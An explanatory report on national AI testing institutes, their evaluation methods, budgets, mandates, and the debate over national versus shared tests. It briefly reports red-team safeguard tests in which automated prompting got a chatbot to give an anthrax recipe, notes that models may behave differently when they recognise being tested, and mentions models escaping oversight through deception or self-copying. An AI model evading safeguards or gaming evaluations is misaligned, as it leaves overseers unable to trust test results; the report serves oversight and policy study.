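# National AI model evaluations: why countries build their own, and whether safety testing is splitting apart

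## National AI testing bodies and what they test

National AI testing bodies are government-backed organizations that test AI models, especially the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and roughly ten other governments have followed. Their official names differ, and the American body is on its third, so this report calls them all "national institutes". Most are small, and of the main ones, only the European Union's AI Office can fine a company.

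### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one at Britain's AI Security Institute, where testers have a model try to break into a corporate network and watch how far it gets and how fast. The attack has 32 steps and would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. By spring 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly.

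That is a test of dangerous capability, meaning what the model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm, regardless of what its maker wants it to do. One variant, an uplift evaluation, measures how much better people do at a harmful task with the model's help than without it. NIST, the US standards agency that hosts the American institute, is taking comments on a draft guide to such evaluations until February 2027.

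In a safeguard test, testers assume that the model has the dangerous knowledge and try to get past whatever keeps the model from sharing it. The same article describes four of the British staff asking a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it declined, they ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. Testers mostly learn how much effort it takes to get past a safeguard. They needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Since the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, it is more useful to know how long a safeguard lasts than whether it can break.

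Capability and safeguard results are easy to confuse in a headline. A model that refuses every question about anthrax may still be able to produce instructions for making it, and a filter that fails within minutes doesn't prove that the model can produce dangerous information.

In tests of everyday behavior, testers give the model ordinary requests rather than attacks and check the answers for harms that ordinary users would meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives false medical information and buggy code as examples. Because there can be thousands of answers, testers often use another AI model, called an automated judge, to score them. Whether an answer is good can also depend on where the user lives, because laws, slurs and common scams differ between countries. A localized test is written for one country's language, laws, social conflicts or typical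 harms, rather than translated from a general test.

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, which is a weakness of all these tests. The British institute studies whether models do this. If they do it often, a good score on safeguards or everyday behavior is less reliable than it seems.

### What testers get to see, and when

A model is a set of trained parameters. A product is that model plus everything a company adds to it, such as standing instructions, filters, a search function, and tools that let it send email or edit files. A test of the model is relevant to every product built with it, while a test of one product shows how that product will behave for its users. Results from one kind of test don't automatically apply to the other, because a filter may block what the model writes, and a mistake that would be harmless in text may delete a database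 when the model has access to tools.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole risk from one isolated part. To avoid it, they propose auditing the company as well, including the models it uses only internally and its protection against theft. National institutes mostly test the model, sometimes together with the developer's safeguards.

Testers also differ in how much access they have to a model. Those with access only to answers can enter prompts and read the responses, as any customer can. Those with access to internals can examine the model's parameters and the activity inside its network. Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors other non-public information about training processes and how the company divides its computing power, along with governance records and interviews with staff. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for rating how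 much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible.

Britain's AI Security Institute has good access to models by the standards of the field, though still some way from the highest levels. It advertises "priority access to top models", but its researchers receive no information about how companies train them, according to The New York Times.

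Open-weight models are an exception, at least for the parameters, which their developers publish for download. An institute can therefore test and look inside these models without anyone's permission. The British institute has used this access to compare their hacking skills with those of closed models. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

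In pre-release testing, an outside body tests a model before the developer makes it available. This leaves time for repairs, but for a closed model it normally requires the developer's cooperation. Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's red team (the staff who simulate attacks), told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

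Anyone with an account can test a model after release, but developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it, and users find new things to do with it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail. An institute that wants its results to stay true therefore has to test both before and after release.

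### How the institutes arose

The British institute goes back to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. Around that time, Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he later told The New York Times. The United States founded its own institute inside NIST the same month, just after President Biden signed an executive order on AI.

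In April 2024, many companies had still not let the British or American institute test their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many were waiting for the two governments to agree on common rules and procedures. The governments agreed that month to run at least one joint test.

Japan opened an institute in February 2024. In May, Singapore gave the role to an existing university center, and the European Commission set up its AI Office. Canada and Korea opened their institutes in November 2024. India and France announced institutes within a day of each other at the end of January 2025, and Australia followed that November.

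Countries organize these bodies differently. France's INESIA brings together existing state bodies, including the national metrology laboratory. India spreads the work across universities and other partners, after a consultation that moved its focus away from regulation and toward setting standards and identifying risks.

Korea's AI Safety Institute combines several purposes. The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reports that it opened in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul, where 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed up as a consortium. The first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to assess and reduce the risks of AI, and to help Korean companies with risk factors that make them less competitive abroad. The institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that need national attention: a model that could help someone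 make or acquire chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could escape human oversight, for instance through deception or by copying itself without consent. The institute also builds test datasets and tools. The OECD's *인공지능안전연구소*, a policy database entry on the institute, lists it among the bodies that the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, establishes.

Governments began linking their institutes almost as soon as they had them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to form what became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By November it had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not among the ten. Kenya, the only African member, joined before giving details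 of any institute of its own.

Counts of national institutes vary for this reason. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up bodies like Britain's, but they link to the Seoul agreement, which was a promise and included the EU. The New York Times names the United States and seven others. Its list includes India and China, which were not founding members of the Network, and omits Korea.

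Members of the Network share methods and run joint testing exercises, in which several institutes plan and carry out tests of the same models together. One exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) and the risk that they leak sensitive information. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" and "institutes" from the group's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator.

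### New names in London and Washington

By then the two oldest members had dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to work on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it gained a team on criminal misuse. He told Parliament that its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech" or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, which his department would address elsewhere.

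*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government's founding document of November 2023, had put both safety and security in scope, so the institute's new name described much of what its staff were already doing. In practice, the new name signalled that they would not test for biased answers, and that anyone who wanted a government test for bias would have to look elsewhere in government.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". NIST (2025) described the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. Its job also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

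While some saw a break, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", citing its work on security vulnerabilities and on domestic and foreign models. Carson seems right about the tests, which still cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but the brief to resist foreign rules is harder to call a continuation.

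CAISI was renamed CAISSI in October 2026, the second American renaming, just after the federal government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its own usage. The new name reveals very little about testing. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) traces the change in terminology to an order by President Trump, who at the same time had technology executives sign a voluntary framework for self-regulation. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 sentence about industry's point of contact almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

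The center's leadership did change in 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that three senior officials are moving to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, adds that the center has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, though it still publishes guidance on testing methods. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

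Some critics fear officials could soften findings to suit the technology industry. Other observers think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

### Size and legal powers

The US center has little money for a testing body in the country that is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October 2026, close to two years' funding at the current rate. The institute also moved closer to the center of government in July 2026, when Britain dissolved its technology department and the institute went to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

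The other institutes have far less. Some of the figures below are opening budgets or plans, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Institute | Founded | Host | Staff or budget | Legal powers | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Nov 2023 | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | 100+ technical staff; £66m a year | None | Cyber, chemical and biological risks; safeguards; persuasion |
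| US CAISSI | Nov 2023 | NIST | $10m a year | None; voluntary agreements | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Feb 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 23 staff | None | Guides to evaluation and red teaming |
| EU AI Office | May 2024 | European Commission | Major hiring push since July 2026 | Can demand information, evaluate models and fine | Enforcing the AI Act for general-purpose models |
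| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$10m a year | None | Research on testing |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | Nov 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Plan: 30+ staff, 10–20bn won a year | Basis in AI Basic Act | Test frameworks, datasets and tools |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Nov 2024 | Federal innovation ministry | C$50m over five years | None | Safety research |
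| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Jan 2025 | IndiaAI Mission | Up to ₹20 crore at the start | None | Research on Indian data and languages |
| France, INESIA | Jan 2025 | Group of existing state bodies | No separate figure | None | Evaluation and security |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Nov 2025 | Federal industry department | A$29.9m over four years | None | Monitoring and testing for government |

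An institute with "None" in the column on legal powers can still test models if companies agree to it. The British institute has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no power to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill. They describe its access as under threat.

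## The case for tests under national control

People who want their country to test AI models itself tend to give several reasons at once. One is control, because a government responsible for public safety should not have to rely on a developer's word or another government's permission. Another is local fit, because the harm a model does depends partly on a country's language, laws and institutions. A third is standing, because a country that can test models has something to offer in negotiations and can help its companies export. Someone could accept any one of these reasons and reject the others, and each would lead a country to build something different.

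### Control

Rishi Sunak gave the best-known version of the control argument in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) pointed out that the only people testing AI for safety were the companies developing it. He said these companies did not always understand what their models might become capable of and had reasons to build as fast as they could. He then made the stronger claim that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security", and that only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe.

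Sunak said Britain would learn to test AI models before regulating them, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government's founding paper for the institute, also noted that most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies, with no common standard of quality, and that no outsider could verify the results. The government thought that only governments could test for national security risks, because such testing takes "very sensitive knowledge".

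*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, explains that the institute tries to start from a risk model, a worked-out route from something an AI model can do to actual harm, such as from skill at coding to an attack on critical infrastructure. The institute then writes tests for the steps along that route. To draw the route in detail, it often needs highly sensitive information about particular ways of causing harm and the people who might use them. A private laboratory can test a model on chemistry, but it would find it much harder to test whether the model can supply the one piece of knowledge that a particular terrorist group is missing.

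These premises don't all support the same conclusion. If the problem is that companies test their own models, any independent tester will do, including a university or another country's institute. If testing requires secret knowledge, the tester has to be a state, but it could be a friendly one. Only the worry about needing foreign permission requires a national tester. That worry became practical in 2026, when the Trump administration asked American developers not to give Britain's institute new models before release, a request it has since reversed, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

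Britain already had its own testers at the time, which weakens the argument. A country can hire its own experts and still depend on others for access to the models. Kim Myung-joo, the director of Korea's AI Safety Institute, told Kim Dong-won of ZDNet Korea that companies do not let the institute in just because it wants to test, so Korea has to secure access through diplomacy and legal rules while it improves its skills (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*).

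One way around the problem is for a country to build its own models. Bae Kyung-hoon, Korea's science minister and deputy prime minister, told the cabinet in August 2026 that AI models are now "national security itself". Bae was arguing for Korean models more than for Korean tests, but the two are connected, because the institute has already run safety evaluations for the government's program to develop Korean models. Building models at home still doesn't solve the problem for the American and Chinese models that many Koreans use.

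The control argument assumes that a state with good testers can get access to the models that matter. The relevant evidence is how foreign developers and their governments have responded to requests for access, and how much testers can learn from open-weight models alone. The argument also assumes that somebody with power will act on the results. Britain's founding paper disclaimed responsibility for release decisions. Kim likewise says that the Korean institute provides evidence but does not license or stop models, and that companies and the government decide. Whether national testing gives a country any actual control therefore depends on its laws.

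### Local fit

The argument from local fit is that safety tests should account for differences between countries, and it has little to do with weapons or secrets. In a June 2026 press release by AIM Intelligence (2026), a company that sells AI safeguards and red-teaming services, Kim said that "AI safety evaluation can no longer rely solely on universal risk criteria" and that risks appear differently depending on a country's laws, institutions and culture. The release announced XL-SafetyBench, a set of localized tests for ten countries that Kim's institute had helped write. Kim therefore had an interest in promoting such tests, but the statement represents the argument fairly.

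The company's main Korean example is jeonse, a kind of lease in which the tenant hands the landlord a very large deposit instead of paying monthly rent. Some frauds target these deposits. A tester who has never heard of jeonse will not think to ask whether a chatbot would help plan a jeonse fraud, and translating an English question about rental scams into Korean doesn't fix this, because the English question concerns a different crime. Some of the other tests concern manners, such as the mistake of recommending chrysanthemums as a gift in France, where they stand for death and mourning.

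In the November interview, Kim said that the same model can also get different safety results depending on whether testers question it in Korean or English. A score from abroad is therefore not enough to judge how safe a model is for Korean users.

The interview took place on the day of Korea's national university entrance exam, and Kim talked about candidates cheating with AI glasses that look like ordinary ones. Kim's point was that AI can harm people who never use it, in this case the honest candidates. The example also shows how much a harm can depend on an institution. Correctly answering a photographed exam question wouldn't count as a failure on most general tests, but in a country where so much depends on one exam, it may be among the first things parents would want checked.

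The case for national tests is that harms differ between countries and translated general tests miss some of the differences, so people who know the country have to write the tests, and they should work for or with the state. The need for state involvement is the weakest part of this argument. Nothing about jeonse fraud is classified, and a bank, a university or a consumer group could write good questions about it. XL-SafetyBench had contributors from Microsoft and BMW as well as the Korean institute, and it covers ten countries, so local knowledge can also go into a shared test.

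A state can collect complaints more easily than a company can. Kim's institute plans to open a portal, perhaps in early 2027, where the public can report harm from any AI product and get help or a referral to the right agency. On November 12 the institute and the science ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers who look for errors and risky behavior. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its evaluations and research, and passes them on to the companies. Kim presents all this mainly as help for people who have nowhere to turn. It would also give testers a steady supply of real Korean cases, which are more useful than guesses about what might go wrong.

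Park Ji-hwan, who runs the Korean AI-testing company ThinkforBL, compares setting AI safety criteria to deciding when to treat high blood pressure. Doctors settled on a threshold after seeing a great many patients, and Park thinks nobody should expect AI safety criteria based on reasoning alone to be right the first time.

Kim is right if models that do well on shared tests fail local ones in ways the shared tests didn't predict. If they do well on both, a separate national test costs money and adds little. The comparison has to use good shared tests, because a local test can easily beat a clumsy translation of one.

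### Standing

One argument for national tests is that they give a country more standing when safety standards are set. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up a joint body for AI safety standards, provisionally named SAFA, by the end of 2026 or early 2027. Its agenda reportedly includes how to test the most advanced models and how to respond to accidents. 김 (2026), in *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다*, takes this as a sign that the discussion is narrowing to the companies and countries that own such models. A country that can find and measure the risks itself can at least bring technical grounds when others propose a standard, instead of having only the choice to accept or reject it.

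Kim Myung-joo says Korea should be a country that discusses sanctions on AI rather than one that has to live under them. Kim also expects governments to need evaluations when deciding whether to restrain a model, and says people often mention national institutes as the evaluators because they are objective state bodies.

Some support for this comes from industry. In October 2026 Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair, told a BBC podcast that Britain was well placed to lead on international AI safety standards. *AI 안전 평가 선도하는 영국…한국도 국제무대 나설 수 있을까* (김, 2026) reports that Smith gave two reasons: Britain has a specialist body that tests advanced models itself, and it has good relations with Washington, which may prefer British standards to European Union rules. Only the first reason concerns testing. Smith was also praising a partner, since Microsoft has an agreement with the British institute.

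Jeon Jong-hong, a standards researcher at the Korean institute's parent organization, doubts that technical work alone is enough to create a standard. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic like to use the word "standard", Jeon said, but writing a document does not give it authority. An international standard needs a public procedure and agreement. The same caution applies to a national institute, because nobody else has to follow its tests, even if they are excellent.

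The other half of the argument is about exports and rests on two hopes, the more common being that tested products sell better. In *한국, AI '모럴 리더십' 잡아야”…안전·신뢰를 수출 경쟁력으로* (정, 2026), a roundtable of Korean officials, academics and executives argues that safety and trust should set Korean AI apart in world markets, instead of being a matter of complying with rules. The participants included executives of Upstage, which makes AI models, and Selectstar, whose business is testing them. Sunak made much the same promise for Britain in 2023, saying that a global leader in safe AI would attract jobs and investment.

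The second hope is to sell the testing itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain's AI assurance industry, which tests and checks AI for customers, accounts for 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. They also cite a government calculation that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, given the right policies. That would be almost twentyfold growth within a few years, so the figure is probably best read as an ambition.

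Testing helps products sell abroad only if foreign authorities or customers accept the test. Kim wants Korean results to count in other countries, so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests for every market. The plan is to align Korean criteria and methods with those of other major countries. This is in tension with the argument that Korea needs its own tests because foreign scores can't show whether a model is safe there. By the same reasoning, a Korean score can't show whether a model is safe in France. The obvious compromise is a common core that every country accepts, plus a supplement that each country adds. How well that works depends on whether governments sign mutual recognition agreements and whether buyers ask for test results at all.

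### Korea as a third-country evaluator

On September 23, 2026, Kim told ZDNet Korea that Korea would step forward if the United States and China needed a third country to carry out evaluations. The United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of serious AI accidents, and China had not yet given a definite answer. Kim said people were even discussing hotlines. But under a notification system, somebody still has to find out whether a notification is true, or whether one side has kept quiet about an accident, and it is hard to imagine either country letting the other examine its most important AI systems.

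*AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026) also quotes Kim's major caveat that this scenario is premature and, for now, a hope. Korea would first need advanced AI technology and the skills to evaluate it. The next day's summit at the White House did not bring the scenario much closer. *美·中 AI 규제 온도차…트럼프 '현상유지' 시진핑 '인간통제'* (정, 2026) reported that President Trump and Xi Jinping both stressed communication, but Trump ruled out new rules to slow development while Xi insisted on human control.

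The idea has two versions. Korea could do the checking by itself, or several national institutes could do it together. In August, Kim offered the joint version to the British, who coordinate the Network, saying that Korea would join actively if the institutes took part together. Kim expects that AI may eventually get something like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That comparison favors the joint version, because the treaty's inspectors work for an international agency, the IAEA, not for any one country.

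Either version would need access to the systems being tested. For some models, neither superpower needs a third country's help. The American center tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 in July 2026 without any help from Seoul. A third country becomes useful for unpublished systems, such as models that a company or an army uses only internally. To judge those, the evaluator would want a copy without safeguards and some proof that the copy is the model actually in use. It would also have to repeat the tests after every important update.

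Korea has six technical evaluators, and its institute has five GPU servers, two of them rented from a commercial cloud, according to documents that the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon obtained (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*). Lee's office doubts that the servers are enough to test models with trillions of parameters properly. The institute could run its tests on the model owner's computers instead, but then it would have to trust the owner not to tamper with the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report on how the United States and China could check on each other, assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification.

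Trust is probably harder to get than hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that rivals want proof because a state that holds back while its rival does not may end up at a strategic disadvantage. If the evaluator wrongly clears one side, the other suffers the consequences. Both therefore have to believe that the evaluator is competent and favors neither.

Korea is a military ally of the United States. *Korea urged to engage with both US, China on AI* (Nam, 2026) reports that experts at a newspaper roundtable in November urged Korea to work with both powers on AI. One of them, Kim Sung-han, called for consultations with Washington about any cooperation with China. That is sensible advice for an ally, but Beijing would hardly accept Korea as a referee if it followed that advice. Britain has the same difficulty. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think its institute could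 be an "honest broker" because it is not a product of either AI superpower, but Britain's closeness to Washington, which Smith considers an advantage, would make Beijing trust the institute less.

Kim Myung-joo thinks Korea can only do the job if it develops advanced AI itself, which the government is trying to do. That would make neutrality harder still, because Korea would be examining its competitors' best models. Lim Jong-in, another participant in the November roundtable, put the American share of the world's capacity to develop such models at 50 percent, the Chinese share at 40 percent and everyone else's at 10 percent. If those figures are right, few countries have the skill to check the two leaders, and most of those that do want to catch up with them.

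The evaluator would also have to keep secrets from both sides. Evidence that a model can break into a certain kind of network could help attackers, and a list of ways around a model's safeguards could help its rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites two precedents for handling such material. Under the "third party rule", intelligence services do not pass on what they receive without the supplier's consent, and the IAEA has similar rules. For Korea, this would mean keeping Chinese secrets from the United States, which helps defend it. Korea would also have to decide how much to publish, because neither side would have much reason to believe a bare "pass" without details that have to stay secret.

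Another precedent in the same commentary offers less support for Kim's idea. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other with their own satellites and other sensors, rather than relying on a third country, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Satellites can find a data center but can't show what the model inside it can do, so a referee may have a larger role in AI than it had for missiles. Even so, Washington and Beijing would surely want to keep their own means of checking, with a third country as a supplement at most.

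### What each argument would have a country build

To test models under its own control, a country needs a secure laboratory with security-cleared staff, experts in hacking and biology, and a lot of computing power. Testing also takes time. The British institute's *Early lessons* sets out three levels of testing, from automated tests that take a few days to studies with human experts that take several weeks, and developers may not want to wait that long before a release. Britain has about 200 people for this work and, according to Lee's office, priority access to £1.5 billion worth of national computing resources. Kim has asked the Korean government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, so that an accident during a test can't spread. The facility is meant for Korean companies to share, but any third-country evaluator would need something similar.

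Testing for local fit requires native speakers, lawyers, and people who know the current scams, but hardly any special hardware. This is also the capacity Korea's institute seems to lack most, despite what Kim has said about national context. Six of the evaluation office's seven staff test for things like cyberattacks and biological risks, and the seventh handles law and norms.

Exporters need testing firms that their customers recognize. Kim says the institute cannot do every evaluation, because judging whether a model helps to make dangerous chemicals and judging whether it gets teenagers addicted take different kinds of expertise. Kim wants specialist companies to do much of the work, with the institute helping them reach a global level. Korea already divides the work somewhat like this. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026) reports that Selectstar tested services that companies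 use, while the institute tested models for dangerous capabilities.

AIDX, a testing firm in Singapore, has about 10,000 test cases, some of them for cultural bias, according to its founder, Yifan Jia (정, 2026, *AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계*). To win customers abroad, such firms need somebody to vouch for them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that Britain's national accreditation service do this, partly so that the government can buy "sovereign assurance" for critical infrastructure from domestic firms.

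Seeking standing in negotiations is closer to seeking control, because it requires the same laboratory, plus a record of results that others trust. Having firms that test customer-service chatbots will not get Korea a place in negotiations with the United States and China.

A rich country could pay for all of this, but Korea's institute has 8.9 billion won for 2026, about one-fourteenth of the British budget by the lawmaker's figures. Lee wants to amend the AI Basic Act so that the institute controls its own budget and hiring, which it can't fully do as part of a larger research organization. If the money comes, it will probably go first to hackers and servers, because Korea is being compared with Britain, Japan and the United States on those. That would help with control and with Kim's hopes for a third-country role, but do very little about jeonse fraud.

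## The case for shared tests

The national institutes in Korea, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Canada all want to test roughly the same models. Companies sell these models worldwide, and few people can test them well. Supporters of shared testing see little sense in every country starting from scratch. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the British institute, said in a December 2025 release from DSIT, Britain's technology department at the time, that developers build and deploy advanced AI systems globally, "so our approach to evaluating them has to be global too".

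The gravest risks are also much the same everywhere. Testing for jeonse fraud takes someone who knows Korean leases, but a model that can help make a pathogen is dangerous in any country. Attackers can use a model to break into a hospital's network from abroad, and a model that escapes human control would be a problem for every country.

One country's carelessness with open-weight models affects all the others. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If another country's testers find the danger a week later, they can warn people, but the model will already be public. That country would have been better off if the developer's own country had run a good test before the release and shared the result.

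In September 2026, leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked for mandatory testing before release, common standards, and "trusted evaluation" for countries in all regions. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at first (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

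In November, France and five other countries signed a more specific text with ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In this *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardized format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Of the six governments, only Canada and France belong to the Network.

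### Cost and comparability

Designing a good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons takes biologists, security experts and a lot of time. Once the test exists, another institute can use it for little more than the cost of running it. If ten institutes each design their own, scarce experts repeat work that colleagues abroad have already done.

Duplicate testing also burdens developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects companies to want similar requirements everywhere, so that they don't have to submit the same information in a dozen slightly different forms or go through many rounds of tests that yield the same evidence. Belfield also thinks the institutes would gain from specializing. One could concentrate on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and another on biology, instead of each putting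 a little money into everything. This is a serious argument for an institute as small as Korea's, whose six evaluators cannot be good at everything. The companies' interest deserves more suspicion, because a single test would reduce their paperwork but also leave them with only one test to prepare for.

The scientific argument for shared tests is that they would make results from different countries comparable. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in one out of five attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will find a success rate of about 20 percent. An institute that allows ten attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will find a rate of about 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). Both results are correct, but a minister who reads both reports might think they were about different models. Results also depend on how long the model may work,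 what tools it has, and how testers score a half-finished attack. Unless institutes agree on these choices, or at least report them, readers cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or the tests.

Some duplication is still useful, as it is elsewhere in science. If the only biology test has a flaw, every country that relies on it will miss the same danger. It is worth paying a second team to repeat the first team's test, or to deliberately try another method on the same question, but running ten tests that differ by accident is mostly a waste.

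### Four ways to share

Institutes can share methods, tools, work or conclusions, roughly in order of how much trust it takes.

Methods are the easiest to share. The Network's first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), covers choices like those in the hacking example.

Shared tools save more labor. Britain's testing software, Inspect, is open source, so another institute can run the same test with the same code. Test questions are harder to share. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, Canada's innovation ministry, sets out the Canadian institute's view that evaluators should publish enough for others to understand and trust a result. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute would still withhold sensitive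 datasets on weapons and hacking, and tricks for getting past safeguards. It would withhold them partly to prevent misuse and partly because published questions can end up in a model's training data, after which a good score means little. Institutes may therefore need to replace a test sooner if they share it widely.

Countries that divide the work have to rely on each other. If Britain covers biology and Japan covers another area, each has to trust the other to do its part well and to share its results, even those it may consider secret.

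Mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's conclusions, takes the most trust. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, and only gradually exploring mutual recognition. That order seems sensible because a government that accepts a foreign result gives up its own check, so it will want to see the foreign testers at work first, for instance in the Network's joint exercises.

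### Fort's three routes to a standard

Shared methods have more force once they become a standard, because lawmakers can make a standard binding by referring to it in legislation. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, compares three groups of countries in which national institutes could work on standards: one plurilateral, one bilateral (at least at its core) and one multilateral. Fort rates each on how fast it can respond to changes in AI, how legitimate the affected countries and groups would consider it, and how much technical expertise it brings.

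| Route | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for the most advanced models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, through the standards organizations ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

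The Seoul signatories are mostly rich allies of the United States. Fort thinks they could agree quickly and revise their standards often, but China and others might reject standards they did not help write. Fort hopes for an "AISI effect", in which other countries copy the standards because the institutes have a good reputation. Most institutes would first need a broader mandate and more staff.

If the United States and China agreed on a standard, much of the world would probably follow. But they would most likely negotiate behind closed doors, without most other countries, industry or civil society. China may be reluctant to join a group of mainly American allies, and in that case Fort proposes that the two countries talk alone.

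The global route to shared tests is through a joint committee of ISO and IEC, which had 39 participating members in 2024, including Brazil and India. A country's general standards organization usually represents it there, so a national institute could do little more than advise. The committee typically revises a standard every five years, so one published in November 2023, when Britain's institute was founded, would not come up for revision until November 2028.

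The first route has become harder since 2024 because its speed depended on governments wanting similar things, and the American center is now tasked with resisting foreign rules. The second route looks a little better than expected, because the accident notifications that the United States has proposed to China are close to Fort's example of a suitable standard.

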